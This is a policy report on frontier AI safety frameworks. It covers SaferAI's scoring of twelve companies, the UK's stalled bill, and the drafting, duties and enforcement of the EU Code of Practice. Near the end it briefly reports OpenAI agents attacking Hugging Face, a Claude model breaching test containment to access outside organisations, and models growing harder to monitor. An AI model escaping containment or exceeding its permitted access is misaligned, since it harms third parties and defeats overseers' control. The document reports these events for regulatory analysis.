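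### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

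The researchers gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, and a moderately detailed account with important gaps earned 50%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

| Company | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying | Overall |
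|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
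| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| *Best of all twelve combined* | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It is more informative than the rankings because it separates what companies have not yet worked out from what they have not adopted. The imaginary company would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry has a good method. It would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or involve their internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

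No company's framework committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. On the danger of humans losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Several also measured their risks relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic had ruled out that comparison in 2023.

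The low totals are measured against a benchmark that describes industries with decades of practice and many past accidents to learn from, and the researchers called it aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that the company does a third of what is necessary for safety. Siméon Campos, one of the evaluation's authors, also co-wrote the paper that the benchmark comes from. The evaluation discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

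Expert scoring has other limits. The SaferAI team weighted the criteria by how important it thought they were, and scorers must use judgement to decide whether a criterion is "partially" or "moderately" addressed. The team had reviewers go over a first set of scores, so its study does not report how often independent scorers agreed, as Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments does. It did publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can challenge any of them. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, which covered a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

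Most importantly, the scores measure only what companies wrote down. A company could earn points for promising outside audits and then choose an incompetent auditor, or it could set a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. It could also ignore its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its testing, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks in July 2025, and that the final framework of August omitted the thresholds.

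For lawmakers, the vague wording may matter more than the scores. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. It is much harder for a regulator to punish a company for breaking a promise to consider pausing than for breaking a promise to pause. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks has the same weakness unless, as in Braithwaite's model, an official can send vague text back.

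### The UK's stalled pledge to legislate

The UK, which had convened the first summit and co-hosted the second, was well placed to turn the commitments into law, but in May 2024 its Conservative government showed little urgency. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

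Some of the people quoted in the government's own announcement expected more than a voluntary commitment. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute independence from ministers. This would have been an unusually direct way to turn companies'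 promises to the British government into law.

In June 2025 UK ministers postponed the bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. As of that July, the UK had passed no regulation on frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). In a version of their evaluation that mentions events of February 2026, Stelling and colleagues name only the EU and California as having rules that refer to company frameworks.

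Part of the difficulty may be that the Seoul text defines a company's "home government" by the location of its headquarters, and none of the signatories has its headquarters in the UK, although Google's subsidiary DeepMind is in London. Britain could still regulate models sold to its residents, as the EU does, but its market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company would lose less by withdrawing. A bill would also have had to settle questions the commitments left open, including whether a regulator could reject a company's threshold and who would decide that a model had crossed it.

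## Who wrote the EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

Unlike Britain, the EU passed a binding law, but it did so before writing the detailed rules. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to apply a year later. The Code of Practice was meant to supply those rules by then. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, whereas in California each developer writes its own framework. But AI companies commented on the drafts, met the experts in workshops closed to everyone else, and could refuse to sign the final code.

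### Why the Act left the detail to a code

For many products, EU law sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to private standards bodies. The AI Act follows this approach. The Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, which could take up to three years (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models late and in a hurry, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and work on standards for these models was still at an early stage in 2025.

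Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Developers can't tell from this text how many tests to run or how much security is adequate.

In a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, lawmakers heavily weakened the binding duties and left safeguards on fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote the report with the German group LobbyControl. If this account is right, the code's drafters inherited disputes that lawmakers had failed to settle.

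Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must encourage and facilitate the writing of codes. It must aim to have a code cover at least four matters:

- how developers keep their technical documentation up to date;
- how detailed their public summaries of training content should be;
- which systemic risks exist in the EU, and where they come from;
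- how developers should assess and manage those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

The AI Office "may invite" all developers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to take part in drawing up a code. Civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". This wording gives developers a more direct role than these groups, but it gives nobody a right to participate. It also leaves open who writes the code.

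The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for finishing the code. If the code could not be finished by 2 August, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write "common rules" itself through an implementing act, which sets out how to apply a law but can't change it. Companies therefore had some reason to accept a code they disliked, because the Commission's rules might be worse for them. This pressure was limited, since the Commission didn't have to write any rules.

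Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but did not define the phrase. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that this could make a code binding on developers that had not signed it. German labour law similarly lets the state extend a collective agreement to a whole sector.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office invited developers, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to apply by 25 August 2024 (European Commission, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the office approached nearly 400 organisations. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions.

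The AI Office also chose the thirteen drafters (five chairs and eight vice-chairs). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including the absence of financial interests), and gender and geographic balance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. The drafters led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and risk governance within companies.

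The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts, revising the text after each one in response to comments made in writing and at meetings. The first, in November 2024, drew 354 written responses, and the second, on 19 December, drew 336. The third came out on 11 March 2025, about a month late, with two commitments for developers of all general-purpose models and sixteen more for developers of models that posed systemic risk. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

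Participants could comment, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to write. In March the Commission was keen to stress that the Code was "written by independent experts", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In July the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP. Independent experts did write the Code, but Virkkunen's description is probably closer to how the last few months of drafting went. According to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), the experts and the AI Office tried in May and June to accommodate industry's concerns as much as possible. Laura Caroli worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the drafting.

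Companies had also shaped the Code before the experts began writing it, and much of its basic design came from them. The third draft required each developer of a model with systemic risk to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in 2023, and 16 companies had promised one in Seoul. The drafters listed "industry best practice" among their influences. According to Caroli and Uuk, the industry's Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in February 2025 that the Code largely corresponded to such practice.

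### How three provisions changed

*External assessment.* Under the third draft, a developer had to have systemic risks independently assessed before putting a model on the market, unless the model was sufficiently safe. After release, it had to help outsiders test the model further. Industry bodies called the assessments burdensome. The final Code kept the requirement, with an exception for models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. Torchio and Goodger expect the exception to matter little, because companies want each release to differ from the last. This may be optimistic, since a company in a hurry to release a model has good reason to claim the exception. According to Torchio and Goodger, the final Code also gives evaluators free access to a developer's most capable versions.

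The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks. The second divided risks into two tiers. Developers had to address risks such as nuclear weapons and the loss of human oversight, but "additional risks for consideration", including risks to fundamental rights, were optional. Google and Microsoft then asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional tier. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which the two companies made this request to EU member states in identical wording.

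The third draft made the change, requiring a developer to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested to Virkkunen. Torchio and Goodger suggest that discrimination had already become optional in the second draft, but then the companies would have had little reason to ask for the change. The shared wording is strong evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters may have had their own reasons for it.

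Torchio and Goodger report that the final text dropped the tiers. Signatories must instead systematically analyse other risks, such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, to determine whether they are systemic. Civil society groups won their argument against an explicitly optional category, but each company does this analysis itself, so it keeps some of the discretion that critics disliked. The final appendix mentions fundamental rights but apparently doesn't name discrimination, since Torchio and Goodger recommend adding it.

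A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The earlier drafts of the code called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers obtained from others. Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof".

The third draft only required developers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. They had to try to find out whether the people who collected the material had respected robots.txt, a file that sets a website's rules for automated crawlers, but they did not have to check individual works. The draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European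 Writers' Council objected that authors, whom the companies had never asked, "now have to prove" that the companies used their work.

In the final text, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. Torchio and Goodger find that the measures essentially cover only data from web crawling. This leaves out other sources, such as users' posts on a company's own platform. Yet the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, said the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse for companies. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said lawmakers had secured important copyright protections.

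### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and urging a pause of the Act. On 3 July the heads of 46 leading European companies asked for a two-year delay to the rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

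Martin Ebers made the most precise version of this objection in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He argued that a code may clarify the Act's duties but not add to them, however reasonable the additions. The Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention independent assessors. It also doesn't require developers to investigate how other people collected their data, or to prevent products built on their models from repeatedly infringing copyright.

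Caroli and Uuk reply that the binding rules are in the Act, and that a company can ignore the Code and demonstrate compliance another way. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Ebers. If regulators treat the Code as the normal standard, a company that does less will have to explain why.

The drafters have a better defence on external assessment. The Act requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", and leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 to use external testers, so the drafters can reasonably argue that the state of the art includes them. Ebers's case on copyright is stronger, because the Act only requires developers to have a policy to comply with existing copyright law, and requiring them to reduce infringement in other companies' products goes further.

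The Code may also fall short of the Act, which requires developers to keep up-to-date information about their models' energy consumption. The Code seems to excuse them from this in some circumstances. The EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that an exemption for missing energy data violated the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

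The Commission had told the complainant that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. In February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify this position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026). If the Commission is right, its power to reject is much less selective than that of Braithwaite's agency, because it would have to reject the entire Code to remove one weak provision. It would be very unlikely to do that over energy data.

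### Privileged access for developers

The drafters themselves listed workshops for model developers among the main features of the process. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. Its sources said the other participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

Everyone else attended working group meetings and crowded plenaries, where they couldn't unmute themselves or post comments but could react with emojis. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled officials telling them then that only minor changes were still possible.

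The imbalance continued to the end. Five members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker risk provisions. They wrote that Parliament had not been consulted on these changes, while most developers had reportedly received the full final draft.

Critics also objected to the AI Office's consultants, a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers, and the policy centre's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about these ties in June 2025. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said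 that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, but could compromise the consultants. According to insiders, the consortium prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. It did not write the Code, but summarising hundreds of comments could still affect which arguments the drafters noticed.

Google, by contrast, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but that is weak evidence of their influence. Caroli and Uuk offer a better defence of the workshops, arguing that it made sense to discuss in detail what was feasible with the companies that would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

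These arguments justify consulting developers separately, but not withholding the minutes or showing the final draft to one side. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and relies partly on anonymous insiders, so its account of how much the access changed the text deserves some caution. Companies' strongest leverage may have come from their ability to refuse to sign, rather than from the workshops. The drafters knew that the Code would achieve little without the largest developers' signatures. One civil society representative said that the officials did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

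### Unelected drafters and the Commission's powers

EU legislation regulates how standards bodies write standards, but no equivalent law governs the drafting of codes of practice. Ebers argues that this left the process without structured rules or democratic safeguards, and put academics in charge of rules that would influence enforcement. Deciding whether discrimination is a systemic risk, for instance, is a political choice as well as a technical one. Torchio and Goodger are less critical. They think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully but became less transparent around the time of the third draft, and they recommend official procedures for writing future codes.

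The drafters recorded meetings with representatives of the European Parliament and the member states, including the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. These meetings gave elected politicians a chance to object, though not a vote on the text. Ebers therefore overstated one point when he wrote that the drafting was happening without input from the Parliament or oversight by member states.

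Ebers also warned that the Commission would exceed its powers if it adopted the third draft through an implementing act, because such acts may not amend or supplement legislation. He assumed that the Code needed an implementing act to take effect. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, but the Commission had still not given the Code general validity when the Ombudswoman opened her inquiry in February 2026. The Commission avoided the clearest legal challenge by leaving the Code voluntary, but the underlying concern remained because a voluntary text can still shape how the Commission interprets the Act.

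In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving up its power to grant codes general validity. An amending law of July 2026 also changed who judges whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board used to share that task, but the Commission now decides after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, as Osborne Clarke's version of the Act shows. The change gives member states less control over future codes. The Commission has used a similar drafting method for a 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content. Six independent experts wrote that code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

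## What the EU Code requires and how it binds, 2025 to 2026

The final Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to developers of all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these companies. Many of the steps resemble those in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The main difference is that a company must also send its reasoning to a regulator, which can fine it for breaking the AI Act.

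### What signatories must do

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it. The office should therefore have it about a week before the release, but the company does not need the office's approval.

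Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company works out for itself whether other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, are systemic.

For each risk, the company describes how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be state of the art, and testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. But the company may express its final estimate as a number, a score or a description in words. It also chooses when during development to run lighter tests, for example after a given amount of computation.

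The Code leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. For each of the four named risks, the company defines "tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must also allow a safety margin and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. These conditions should rule out the vaguest thresholds in the frameworks that companies had published by 2025, but they don't fix where a tier should be. One company could set a tier at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, while another could set it at a model that helps an expert design a new one, and both tiers could be measurable.

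If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It may have to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The companies in Seoul made a similar promise, but several then left all or part of it out of their frameworks, which a signatory of the Code can't do.

Companies also choose their safeguards. They might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or release it to a small group first. These safeguards have to withstand people who try to get around them.

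To protect model weights, each company sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it will defend against. These must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state, but they need to include a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects an attack from one. An appendix lists specific security measures, including sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop a model from reaching other systems. A company can replace these measures with others that achieve the same aims.

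For each model, the company writes a Model Report describing its test results, its safeguards, its reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. The company sends these reports, and reports of serious incidents, to the AI Office by fixed deadlines. The deadlines for incident reports run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

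| What the company sends to the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Model Report | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith |
| Updated report on its most capable models | Generally every six months |
| First report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
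| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies have less discretion over these deadlines than over anything else in the chapter. But they can submit the Model Report on the day of release, so the AI Office will normally read it after people have started using the model.

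Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A company is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable if qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to offer them attractive terms. The effect of the testing requirement largely depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on this question.

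The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Midas Project could grade companies on their Seoul commitments because those commitments called for public documents. A watchdog group grading companies on the Code might lack important details that they gave only to the AI Office.

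### How an optional code gains legal effect

Signing the Code is optional, but complying with the Act is not. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds the duties on systemic risk. Under both articles, a developer can demonstrate compliance in one of three ways:

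- *A harmonised standard.* Once the EU publishes a standard for these duties, a developer that follows it will benefit from a "presumption of conformity". Regulators will have to treat the developer as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.
- *A code of practice.* Until then, a developer may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.
- *Alternative adequate means.* A developer that uses neither has to satisfy the Commission that its own measures are good enough.

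A code carries less weight than a standard. In their statement of the Code's objectives, Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, the Commission could find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the Act. This is unlikely in practice, because the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, they were assessing the Code's text, not any company's conduct.

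By February 2026 the Commission had not given the Code general validity, a step that might have bound companies that had not signed it. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same duties under the Act as Google, which signed, but it can still choose measures other than the Code's to fulfil them.

Refusing to sign does have drawbacks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* links signing to increased trust from the regulator. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and explain how they comply. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

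These incentives can make the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, infers from them that the office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, though, a non-signatory has to comply with the Act's articles, not the Code's chapters. If the AI Office treats the chapters as the standard for everyone, Martin Ebers's objection that the Code adds to the Act becomes much stronger.

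Signatories also have a say in how the Code is applied. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistency. The safety chapter uses loose terms such as "appropriate" and "adequately qualified" throughout, so discussions about their meaning could matter almost as much as the drafting did. Civil society groups don't develop models, so they can't join the taskforce by signing the Code.

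### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the industry the safety chapter covers.

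Signing the Code may change more for Mistral than for most signatories. The French company had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by December 2025. Under the Code, it must write one for any model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office, though it might not have to publish more than a summary.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. In a statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Act still requires xAI to meet its transparency and copyright duties, and the Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by alternative adequate means. Because companies could sign single chapters, xAI joined the safety commitments but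 avoided the ones it disliked.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published its own safety framework, so it was not objecting to such frameworks in general. Its complaint is close to Ebers's criticism of the third draft, and both are stronger on copyright than on safety.

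Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list, and neither are Apple and Nvidia, which had both signed the White House commitments. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the US government accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. Meta's refusal to sign is evidence against the strongest version of that charge, because the company kept its right to operate in the EU. But a company that expects closer scrutiny if it refuses is still under some pressure to sign.

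### Powers and fines from August 2026

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The delay gave companies time to prepare, but the Commission had to use other laws until it ended. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

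A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the Commission's new powers, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. In 2025, 46 European companies had asked for a delay to the rules on general-purpose models as well. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office still began enforcing those rules on schedule, on 2 August.

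The Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model.

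The Commission can also take a model off the market. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A company that sells access to a few leading models could lose more from exclusion from the EU market than from a fine. But the Commission has more experience threatening AI developers with such a power than using it, and a recall would also harm European businesses that build products on the model.

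### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about:

- their protection against the theft of a model by people or by AI;
- the access they give to outside evaluators;
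- their response to safety recommendations from outside;
- their monitoring of how people use released models.

These questions closely follow the safety chapter. The office also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, how they comply with EU copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for failing to answer. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the office had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

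The AI Office then turned to two security failures from that summer. The first was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the second, which Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

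The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. The office also asked whether the breaches had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts who advise the office, contributed some of the questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

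The White House never collected this kind of information on its 2023 commitments. In the EU, a company that sends too little can expect a second letter, backed by a penalty. The public benefits less directly, because the Commission has not published the answers.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson's response that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It had therefore not opened formal proceedings against either company, and neither had been fined under the Act over the incidents.

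### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic would face a difficult legal question, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating them instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

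The Act's text supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. This wording would make little sense if the Act ignored everything a company did before release. But the Act explicitly exempts testing before release, and the Commission can't expand the Act's scope by interpreting one duty generously. The Commission's case would be much easier if the agents had run on models already available in the EU, or if released products had the same weaknesses.

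The Code is clearer, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to manage risks throughout a model's development. However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for breaching the Code alone. If the lawyers are right, the Code's promises about early testing have no more force in EU law than the White House commitments had in the United States, even though the Code is officially endorsed.

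### How well the AI Office can check companies' reports

Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office has to find out whether companies' reports are accurate. In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign and research groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. This weakness comes from the Code's design, which lets a company choose its own tiers, run most of the tests and write the report. An inaccurate report could therefore look much like an accurate one.

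The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety staff across the office. The staff can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, and the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's models. A few dozen specialists can study a small number of companies in some depth, especially with access to their models. They are less likely to notice a problem that a company has left out of its report, so the office will probably need tips from employees to find the worst violations.

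## California writes firms' own safety frameworks into law, 2024 to 2026

California's law on frontier models relies on developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The state has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and examine their models. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have held developers to a standard of care set by the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which made companies' own safety frameworks enforceable.

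### The standard of care in SB 1047

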